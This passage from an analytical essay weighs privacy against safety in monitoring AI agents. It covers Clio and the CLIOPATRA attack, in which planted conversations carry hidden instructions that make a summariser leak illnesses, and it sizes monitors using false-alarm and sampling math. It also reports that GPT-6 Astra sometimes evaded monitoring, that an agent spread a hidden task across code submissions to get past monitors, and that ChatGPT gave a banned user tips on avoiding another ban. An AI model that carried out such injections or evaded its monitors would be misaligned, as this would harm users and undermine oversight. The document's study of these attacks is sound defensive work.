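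Consumers arguably have more to lose, since they ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages as well as their work. The difference is also arbitrary from Tom's point of view. If Nadia answered him from her personal account, someone at the developer could read about his hospital appointment under rules that wouldn't apply if she sent the same message from her work account.

### Studying conversations in bulk

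Developers also want to know what people use AI for, and nobody has to read individual conversations to find out. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose in 2024. It works in stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the task, leaving out private details. Nadia's errand might become "arrange a meeting with a client by email".
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups called clusters.
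3. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Another model grades each summary from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.
6. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with "business writing" and work down to "schedule client meetings".

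Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way would cost about $49. To test Clio's accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the test data, because Claude had been evasive when they asked it to write such conversations. Staff also had to read some real conversations to check the system. They compared 200 with Clio's descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate.

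Clio's privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of them contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the final summaries. A model did this grading, and in a separate test it graded about 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. These are good results for ordinary conversations, but nobody in the test was trying to make Clio reveal anything.

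When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid, because a rule that hides small groups would also hide a lone attacker, but it means that Clio's privacy results apply only to its use for research. A company that wanted to do both research and misuse detection would need two separate systems with separate access, or the research would become an excuse for the more intrusive monitoring.

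### Filling the group with fakes

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. They attacked their own copy of the system, using real public chats mixed with 100 artificial medical ones, so no real patient was at risk.

Suppose an attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If the system discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 that mention the same facts. When the target's conversation lands in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a summary. The 49 fakes also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the illness. The minimum cluster size is meant to hide each person among many others, but it doesn't protect the target here because the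 attacker wrote all the other conversations.

How well this worked depended on which models ran the copy. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker could confidently name the illness in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker made a confident guess in only 17% of cases, though every one was correct. An attacker who also guessed when unsure, with another AI model's help, was right 39% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

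Adding more chats also lowered the attack's success rate, because the fake chats were less likely to be grouped with the target's. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attacker could extract the illness in 2% of cases, even when they knew five symptoms. Real Clio runs can include a million conversations or more, so the risk to any particular person is probably small, though not zero. The people at risk would be those whom somebody had a reason to target.

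Annamalai and colleagues took 163 summaries from which they had extracted an illness and ran them through the final privacy check, in which a model grades each summary. The model rejected none of them and gave more than half the top mark. The explanations it generated were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information. It assessed each fact separately, so it did not account for an attack that combined them.

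The attack could matter more now than when Anthropic first built Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. An outside audit failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and see the results, which wider access makes possible. In response, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, and it is exploring better filtering and tighter access. Until it has tested these measures against planted conversations, limiting who sees the most detailed clusters seems safer.

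### A mathematical limit on what a summary reveals

Clio relies on models to notice and remove private details. An alternative is to limit mathematically how much any one conversation can affect the published result, which is the idea behind differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one includes Nadia's. A method M is differentially private if, for any possible result E,

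Pr[M(with Nadia's) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(without it) is in E] + δ

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.04. A result with a 10% chance of appearing without Nadia's conversation then has at most a 10.4% chance of appearing with it, so anyone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether her conversation was there.

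The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If the whole budget of 0.04 is used for one count, the noise typically changes the count by about 25. That hardly matters for a cluster of 10,000 conversations, but for a cluster of ten the noise would typically be larger than the count itself.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that applies the idea to chatbot conversations. The system finds clusters with a noisy method and adds noise to their sizes before dropping the small ones. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from each cluster. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone, so hidden instructions in a conversation, like those in the attack on Clio, can't reach it.

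Stronger privacy protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. At their weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics, but at the strongest it covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which allows one conversation to make a result about 55 times more likely. Models that compared individual summaries usually rated Urania's higher, but they gave both systems very low marks when scoring each separately. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, considers five methods that offer strict guarantees, including Urania.

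A much tighter privacy budget can work when the sample is large and the questions are broad. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Without looking at any images or individual prompts, they sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and found, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations in the clusters about social media trends involved pictures of people. Random sampling helped protect privacy, because any given conversation may not have been in the sample.

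Differential privacy also weakened the attack on Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues ran it against Urania with Claude models, the share of confident guesses that were right fell from 100% to 48%, even at an ε of 25, a privacy guarantee far too weak for most purposes.

The guarantee in both Google studies covers one conversation, but people have many. If Nadia had 50 in the sample, an ε of 0.04 for each would add up to 2 for all of them together. A result with a 10% chance of appearing without her conversations could then have about a 74% chance with them. Tom has the same problem if he comes up in dozens of her conversations. Researchers can protect all of a user's conversations as a unit, but the results then lose more detail. That still wouldn't cover someone who appears in the conversations of several users.

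These methods make open browsing unnecessary for learning how people use agents in general. Developers should choose a noisy summary over a detailed one when both are equally useful. These methods can't replace a reviewer investigating one suspicious account, because they are designed to hide the effect of any single conversation.

### When a court wants the conversations

A developer can limit what its own staff read and still have to give the same data to outsiders. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted users' conversations as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary business customers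 of OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had proposed a less intrusive method: searching the sample and producing only the conversations relevant to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most of them had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper.

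Removing names gives users only limited protection. In the attack on Clio, models instructed to leave out personal information still revealed ages, symptoms and illnesses. Court restrictions on who may see the sample and how they may use it therefore matter at least as much as the redaction.

The copyright case was still unresolved as of November 2, 2026, when publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The US government has sided with OpenAI (The Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The news organisations have also asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright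 Fight*). A developer can thus face complaints from users for keeping their conversations and from opponents in court for deleting them. Adopting a written deletion schedule before any dispute begins would help it show that it wasn't destroying evidence.

### When staff know something the police don't

In February 2026, a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems detected conversations about violence. After the attack, the company said it had considered telling the police at the time of the ban, but decided not to because the conversations didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

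The ban didn't end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026) investigated later conversations. These conversations included tips on how to avoid another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

OpenAI now faces several lawsuits. In July, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) reported that the province was planning to take action over the company's failure to notify the police. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal government said the report on the conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao,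 *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is contesting the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

A ban stops someone from using a product, at least until they open another account, but it does little to protect the people they might attack. If the aim is to protect those people, a police report is harsher than a ban but much more effective, so the necessity test doesn't rule it out. The balancing test is harder to apply, because very few of the many people who write about violence commit it.

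Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and five of the users will go on to attack someone (the numbers are invented). Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, they report 2,000, including four of the five. The looser rule therefore adds three future attackers and 1,897 people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those people might get help, but others might have armed officers come to their door because they wrote a short story. Saving even one life would count heavily in favor of the looser rule, though the comparison also depends on what the police can do with 2,000 reports.

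A developer has options between staying silent and making a full report to the police. It could have a second, specially trained reviewer check borderline cases, or watch for new accounts opened by someone it has banned, which would require keeping some identifying information about that person. If it does go to the police, it can apply OpenAI's rule for teenagers and share only what the police need to prevent harm. That might include a name and the threatening passages, but not two years of questions about homework and health.

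A person has to read a conversation before the company can judge whether to report the user to the police. A severity score can't show whether the user is planning an attack or writing a thriller, so a company that relied on scores alone would wrongly report many people. The case for letting reviewers open flagged conversations is therefore strongest where someone's life may be at risk.

The lawsuit in New York seems to be a reason to keep less data, and the shooting a reason to disclose more. The two are compatible because they concern different data. The publishers wanted millions of ordinary conversations, while the shooter's account was one that OpenAI had already flagged. If OpenAI had routinely deleted unflagged conversations within days, it would have had far fewer to give the publishers, and its reviewers would have known just as much about the account they banned. However, quick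 deletion protects users only until a judge orders the company to stop, as Wang did.

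## How much monitoring is enough: a worked example

A rule that an overseer may collect "only what is needed" has no meaning until somebody says what the monitoring has to achieve. Nadia's firm may need no records at all if it doesn't mind a client's message going astray now and then, but it can justify keeping every word if it never wants to miss a mistake. Regulators of AI models have a similar difficulty because, as Mougán and colleagues note, they lack methods for deciding how much testing is proportionate.

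Monitoring is sufficient when it catches a stated harm by a deadline and misses no more than a tolerated share of cases. The firm has to define the harm, the deadline and the tolerated share before it can ask whether a less intrusive monitor would be enough.

### A harm, a miss rate and a deadline

"Misuse of the agent" is too vague to be a stated harm, because almost any data might help to detect it. An engineer can work out which data are needed to detect a more specific harm, such as "The agent sends a client's information to someone outside the conversation."

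Every monitor misses something, so a firm that sets no tolerated miss rate has accepted one without knowing what it is. Writing the rate down is awkward because no firm likes to admit that one leak in ten may get through. The rate also has to include sessions that the monitor never sees. OpenAI's monitor for its in-house coding agents leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly on unusual set-ups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That omission adds little to the miss rate unless leaks are concentrated in those sessions.

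The deadline for a first flag depends on when the harm becomes irreversible. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent that a user draws into a phishing scheme. At message 25 of the conversation, the agent commits to sending a fake email. It then collects the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A first flag between those two messages counts as timely. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

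Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations. They used a standard score that ignores timing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 when the user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and 0.99 on prompt injection. But all the monitors were poor at placing their first flag inside the window for the split requests. For prompt injection, the typical window was only two messages long.

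An email can't be taken back once the agent has sent it, so Nadia's firm needs its check to happen before sending. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent's work and can pause a conversation, but harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. That may be good enough for an overnight coding task, but it would not be enough for a misdirected email, however accurate the monitor was.

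### What a sample can show

The simplest way to read less is to read only some sessions. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions and reviewers pick sessions at random. Each session has a 1 − p chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that n sessions are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance down to δ (delta), the reviewers need

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a fault in one session in 10,000, and a 5% chance of missing it altogether, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000.

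| How common the fault is | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of sessions, so a developer with 10 million sessions a day could read 30,000 of them and leave 99.7% of that day's traffic unread. To read as many, Nadia's firm, with perhaps 200 tasks a day, would have to read everything for 150 working days. A small firm can't learn much about rare faults from its own records, so it has to rely on the developer's figures or on tests.

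These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they spot 80% of cases, they must review about 37,000 sessions instead of 30,000.

Estimating how common the fault is takes far more sessions than finding one case. If it occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 30,000 would contain three cases on average, but it could easily contain one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 cases, and therefore a million sessions. For a fault that occurs once in 100 sessions, 10,000 sessions would be enough.

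Sampling can't prevent a particular disaster. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers coped with the volume of traffic by logging, for example, one packet in 1,000. That works when an attack involves thousands of packets. But if a single session wipes a company's records, a one-in-1,000 sample has a 0.1% chance of including it, and even then the reviewer would probably open it after the records were gone.

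The developer's aim therefore determines how many sessions it may read. Reading every session fails the necessity test if the developer only wants to know how often its agents name the wrong client. To stop each leak, it needs some kind of check on every session that could leak something.

### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

A machine has to do that check, and its false alarms determine how much people end up reading. Suppose a developer runs 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

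True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is genuine. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions, discusses this problem as the base-rate fallacy. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

The effect is easy to miss in published tests because harmful cases are common in them. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests how soon monitors catch rogue agents, the best monitor detected 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal ones. Since 8.1% of the runs were rogue, about 60% of its flags were correct. If one session in a million were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 560,000 false flags a day and fewer than ten true ones.

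If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, 10,000 flags would occupy more than 100 people full time. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the work of people who had done nothing wrong, and they might also get worse at the job. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts there routinely miss critical signals among the false alarms.

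Suppose a second automated stage examines only the flagged sessions and keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions flagged per day | Innocent sessions flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Both stages | About 8.6 | About 100 |

One flag in 13 is now genuine, and one person could read all the flags in about nine hours. But monitoring now misses roughly one more case every two days.

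Whether the necessity test requires the second stage depends on the tolerated miss rate. Together the two stages miss 14.5% of harmful sessions, which is acceptable if the developer tolerates 15% but not if it tolerates only 10%. However, the developer can make the first stage more sensitive, because the second will remove most of the extra false flags. Suppose a lower threshold raises the first stage's detection to 95% and its false flags to 0.5%. The two stages then catch slightly over 90% of harmful sessions and flag about 500 innocent ones. That matches the single stage's detection with a twentieth of the false flags, so a developer that sent the single stage's flags straight to human readers would fail the test.

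The calculation also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both mistake a plumber's invoice for a phishing attempt, the second stage doesn't correct the first stage's error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built for Anthropic to block requests for help with weapons. It reports that an activation probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks.

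A second stage doesn't have to examine everything suspicious, either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a low-compute probe with two thresholds, so that a more compute-intensive language model needs to read only the cases that score between them.

### How the assumed rates compare with real ones

Deployed systems flag far more than 0.1% at the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filters on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The first stage passed about 5.5% of it to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The second stage therefore kept about 0.9% of what it received, close to the 1% assumed above. Anthropic's coding monitor does worse than assumed. Its second stage keeps almost 5% of the false flags. It kept about 89% of the true flags on real cases of overeager behaviour and 96%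 on 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

| System | Flagged by first stage | Flagged after both | Left per 10 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Filters tested by Cunningham and colleagues | 5.5% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Anthropic's coding monitor, harmless actions | 8.5% | 0.4% | 40,000 |

The rows use different units, since the worked example counts whole sessions and the coding monitor checks single tool calls. If each call has a 0.4% chance of a false flag, a session with 25 calls has almost a 10% chance of at least one. At Gusto, a customer of Anthropic, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, though some of those blocks are presumably correct.

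A firm can tolerate many more false alarms when an alarm leads to a refusal or a retry, as in these two systems, than when it leads to somebody opening Tom's mail. It should therefore set separate thresholds for blocking an action and for showing it to a person.

Precision, the share of flags that are genuine, doesn't carry over from a test to real traffic. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it reported that a first-stage filter found 96% of conversations about biology and that a second-stage monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones with 64.7% precision. But OpenAI measured the second stage on deliberately difficult examples. On ordinary traffic, where far fewer biology conversations are dangerous, its precision could be much lower.

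Detection rates are even less certain. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 constructed scenarios. Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. Some of the actions in the outside test were of kinds that never reach the monitor, but the monitor also missed 70% of those that did. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the monitor with invented cases, Anthropic gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These tests used different attacks and probably different versions, so Nadia's firm can't learn from any of them how often the monitor would miss a hijacked mailbox agent.

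Small tests can also understate the false alarm rate. The agent security system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting. By the sampling formula, that result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of nearly 6%. At its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of the 50, including emails, largely because its classifier had learned from the text of attacks and not from normal agent behavior.

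A firm can use the same formula to test its own monitor. If the monitor catches all of 29 planted hijackings, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of them in general. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% takes 59 planted hijackings, and fewer than 1% takes 299, again with none missed. The firm can write the test messages itself, so the test doesn't use anyone's mail, but planted attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

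### Taking the tool away

An agent that can't send email doesn't need an email monitor. In *Parallax*, an agent with no tools loaded can't propose any actions, so the false alarm rate is zero by design. OpenAI similarly doesn't run its new monitor on GPT-6 Astra in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

Limits on agents depend on predicting failures, but less than Srikumar and Nguyen suggest. They object that limits assume you can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the ones you can't. A firm that removes the send button has to predict that sending could do harm, but not why the agent would send the wrong thing. It also has to find every other way the agent could send something. Calendar software usually emails an invitation to each guest, so an agent without a mail tool may still be able to send text to a stranger.

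Limits make an agent less useful, and the necessity test doesn't account for that loss. Taken literally, the test would favour removing every tool, since an agent that does nothing is safe and reads no one's messages. The firm therefore has to hold the job fixed as well as the harm. Nadia's agent must be able to read a client's message, find a free time and reply, so the firm compares only the arrangements that let it do all three.

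In one such arrangement, the agent would write drafts and Nadia would send them. She might approve the drafts without reading them, as Claude Code's users seem to do with permission prompts. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A letter to a client in Nadia's name is probably more like a plan than a permission prompt, so she may well read it, though she may stop if she has 40 a day.

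Narrower access has fewer drawbacks. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber suggests reviewing an agent's data access field by field. A purchasing agent may need a supplier's risk score but not its litigation files, and it should lose access when the task is done. Nadia's agent could be limited to recent messages from one named client and a calendar that shows only which hours are free.

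Some limits require a lot of reading. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) ties each tool to a purpose and each purpose to the kinds of data it needs. For example, a shop's agent may send marketing emails only if the customer's consent is on record, and a customer typing "I already consented" isn't enough. To enforce such rules, the software has to recognise what personal data a message contains. When the researchers made that recognition imperfect, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false alarm rate reached 16%. The system also logs every event it sees, including the ones it blocks. Unlike a rule that compares two email addresses, which reads nothing about Tom's health, a limit of this kind is a monitor and has to pass the same test as one.

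Once the firm has set the agent's limits, it can match the monitoring to what the agent can still do. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiered monitoring of this kind and complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. Claude Code already has tiers for single actions. Reading, searching and edits inside the project that the user can undo go ahead unchecked, while most other actions go to the monitor. These tiers suit code, where reading changes nothing. In a mailbox, reading exposes Tom, so the tiers have to account for what the agent can see as well as what it can break.

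| What the agent may do | A bad outcome | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to one named client | A poor draft that Nadia deletes | Metadata and planted tests |
| Send replies within a conversation | A false statement to a client | Address rule and scanner for hidden instructions |
| Search the whole mailbox and write to anyone | One client's secrets reach a stranger | The above, plus a two-stage check on every action |
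| Pay invoices | The money is gone | The above, plus a monitor that reads the reasoning and a second person's approval |

Tiers have to match the agent's current permissions, which tend to loosen over time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

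### A regime for the mailbox agent

Suppose the firm chooses the second tier. The agent can read recent messages from the client Nadia names, see when she is free, and reply only to people already in the conversation. These limits don't remove the danger of hijacking, because an attacker who writes to Nadia is in the conversation too. But the agent can see little that an attacker could steal. At worst, a hidden instruction could probably make the agent tell a client something false, such as a new bank account number for paying the firm's bills.

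The firm decides that its scanner must catch at least 90% of hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. The agent must never send a reply to an address outside the conversation, which a simple rule can ensure. Complaints may arrive up to six months later.

| Purpose | Data read | Data kept | Period | Reader | Trigger for escalation | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies in the conversation | Email addresses | Result of the check | 6 months | Software | Three blocks in a row go to Nadia | When the agent gets a new tool |
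| Catch hidden instructions | Each message the agent opens | Nothing, unless flagged; then the trajectory | 14 days | Software, then a trained colleague who starts with an excerpt | Second stage confirms the flag | Every 3 months, with 29 planted tests |
| Notice repeated faults | Results of the two checks above | Date, account and type of fault | 45 days | Software | Five marks on one account | Every 6 months |
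| Answer complaints | Nothing until someone complains | Event log with hashes; tool calls stored separately | Log 6 months, tool calls 30 days | One named investigator | A complaint or confirmed flag stops deletion | Yearly |
| Learn how common faults are | The developer's statistics, invented mail | Totals | No limit | Anyone at the firm | Rate doubles | Every 3 months |

The periods are judgements, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones. Fourteen days gives the colleague time to deal with a flag after a holiday. The firm keeps no separate copy of the emails because they are still in the mailbox. It keeps none of the agent's reasoning because an agent with so few powers can't do much harm, even with a hidden plan.

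At 200 tasks a day, the firm has about 50,000 a year. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would raise 50 false alarms, roughly one a week, and the colleague would easily have time to read them all without a second stage. The second stage is there because each false alarm would otherwise mean that someone at the firm reads a client's message for no reason.

If the firm's agent runs on GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT or OpenAI's main interface for developers, OpenAI's monitor also reads the conversation, including Tom's message, and the chain of thought, whatever the firm has put in its own table. OpenAI says this respects zero data retention. The firm can receive the monitor's alerts, so it should check whether the monitor catches hidden instructions well enough that the firm doesn't need its own scanner.

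### Three changes

The monitoring regime is sufficient only for the conditions it was designed for. If those conditions change, only the affected cells of the table should need revision.

| What happens | Cells that change | Cells that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers split an instruction across several emails | Hidden instructions: data kept, period, trigger, review date | Data read, reader |
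| False flags rise tenfold | Hidden instructions: trigger, review date | Data read, data kept, period |
| A much more capable model arrives | Every review date; possibly the agent's permissions | Periods, until tests give a reason to change them |

Suppose the firm faces a new threat in which attackers spread an instruction over three emails. A scanner that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Pramod and colleagues cite work on coding agents that suggests a less intrusive response than storing all client mail and rescanning it together. In that work, an agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions got past monitors that were just given more history, but a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught it. The firm could therefore keep a running suspicion score for each conversation for 45 days, without storing any text, and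 plant some split attacks to test whether the score catches them. If it doesn't, the firm now has a reason to store the mail.

**A rise in false flags.** In January, before a tax deadline, clients send messages full of "urgent" and "pay today", and the scanner's false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The first stage now raises two false flags a day instead of one a week. A rise in flags could also come from more attacks, so the colleague should read excerpts from a random sample of 29 flagged messages. If all 29 are false alarms, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the flags are genuine. It can then adjust the scanner, but it has to repeat the planted tests before relying on the new setting, because a change that reduces false alarms can also make the scanner miss attacks. If the firm kept flagged mail for longer because nobody had had time to read it, clients would lose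 privacy because of the scanner's mistakes.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a more capable model can need more monitoring and also be harder to monitor. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cyberattack ability, and its reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded by extending its monitor to nearly all outside use of the model with tools, which required significant computing power.

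But Astra also resisted 99.79% of the hijacking attempts in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for the older model. Suppose the firm's clients forward 1,000 malicious emails a year and the attacks succeed at the rates in that test. About 38 would hijack the older model and about two would hijack Astra. A scanner that catches 90% would then prevent two hijackings a year instead of 34, while reading just as much of Tom's mail. It may still be worth running, since real attackers adapt and one false bank account number could be expensive, but the firm would have to justify it again.

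The firm also has to decide what the new model may do in the meantime. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra before making it more widely available to its staff as a coding agent. Nadia's firm can do something similar at almost no cost by limiting the new model to writing drafts, running the 29 planted tests, and letting it send messages again if it passes.

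## Arguments for and against making the standard binding

Nadia's firm designed its monitoring regime voluntarily. A binding standard would require every overseer to do similar work: compare its monitor with less intrusive ones, switch if one of them catches as much, and defend its choice to someone outside the company. The GDPR already requires something like this when companies process personal data in the EU, but it doesn't specify what that means for monitoring agents.

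### Four premises

The case for a binding standard rests on four premises:

1. Monitoring burdens people who have done nothing wrong.
2. Anyone who imposes such a burden needs a justification.
3. A burden that adds nothing to safety has no justification.
4. Overseers won't find the lighter method unless somebody makes them look.

If all four are true, somebody should make them look.

Monitoring clearly burdens innocent people, because nearly everyone it covers is innocent. In the earlier example, only ten of 10 million daily sessions were harmful. Many of the people affected don't know that an agent is involved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU privacy supervision of several global technology companies, warns in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know about the agent. The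 size of the burden is more debatable, since it depends on who reads a message and how long the company keeps it.

Some people will object that a private company doesn't have to justify terms its customers accepted. That may be true of a customer who read the terms and could have chosen another product. But Tom never accepted any terms, and Nadia's employer chose the tool for her.

Requiring every added burden to improve safety could rule out a heavier monitor that has other advantages, such as a lower cost. Suppose a monitor that reads everything costs $1 million a year, and a lighter one that catches just as much costs $1.2 million. The more intrusive monitor then saves $200,000 a year. If the rule ignored cost, companies would have to spend any amount to avoid a trivial intrusion, but the rule would be useless if any saving could justify more intrusion. The Court of Justice of the European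 Union's use of the word "reasonably" probably allows a rule between these extremes.

This premise also means that the argument rules out only D of the four regimes compared earlier, because D caught no more than a lighter regime. Anyone who wants the law to forbid a monitor that catches slightly more but greatly reduces privacy needs a separate argument about balancing detection against privacy.

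### Whether overseers look without being told

The claim that overseers won't look for themselves is the easiest to dispute, because it is a claim about how companies behave.

Some of the evidence supports making the standard binding. According to the Data Protection Commission, several companies planned to train their models on data that an agent or a similar tool had extracted from private messages, but dropped the plan after the regulator intervened. Ten large AI developers also changed their data practices, or promised to, after the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined them (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Both cases concern training, though, where more data can mean a better product. A developer has less to gain from hoarding data for monitoring, so it may give up the practice more easily.

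The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule is evidence against making the standard binding, because Anthropic and OpenAI both developed designs that leave content with the customer, apparently without an order from any regulator. Companies also sometimes choose a lighter monitor for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, stopped its coding monitor from reading tool results so that the monitor would be harder to manipulate.

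But the retention dispute doesn't show what companies would do without the law. The customers objected partly because they had legal duties of their own, and they could take their business elsewhere. Consumers didn't get the new designs, and third parties had no part in the negotiation. The evidence better fits a narrower version of the premise, that overseers look for lighter methods when these also suit them or an important customer, and have much less reason to look on behalf of anyone else. That is enough to support a duty that protects consumers and people like Tom, but it is a weaker reason to regulate what a developer agrees with a bank.

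A regulator could test the premise by asking 20 developers for any comparisons of monitors they wrote before launch. If 15 had compared several options, a new duty would add little, but if only two had, the case for a duty would be strong.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a duty to look would do more good than harm. Companies might respond by filling in templates that nobody reads or delaying useful safeguards until their lawyers approve them. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO has asked companies whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped their use of agents. Their answers may provide some evidence on this.

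### Threats nobody has seen yet

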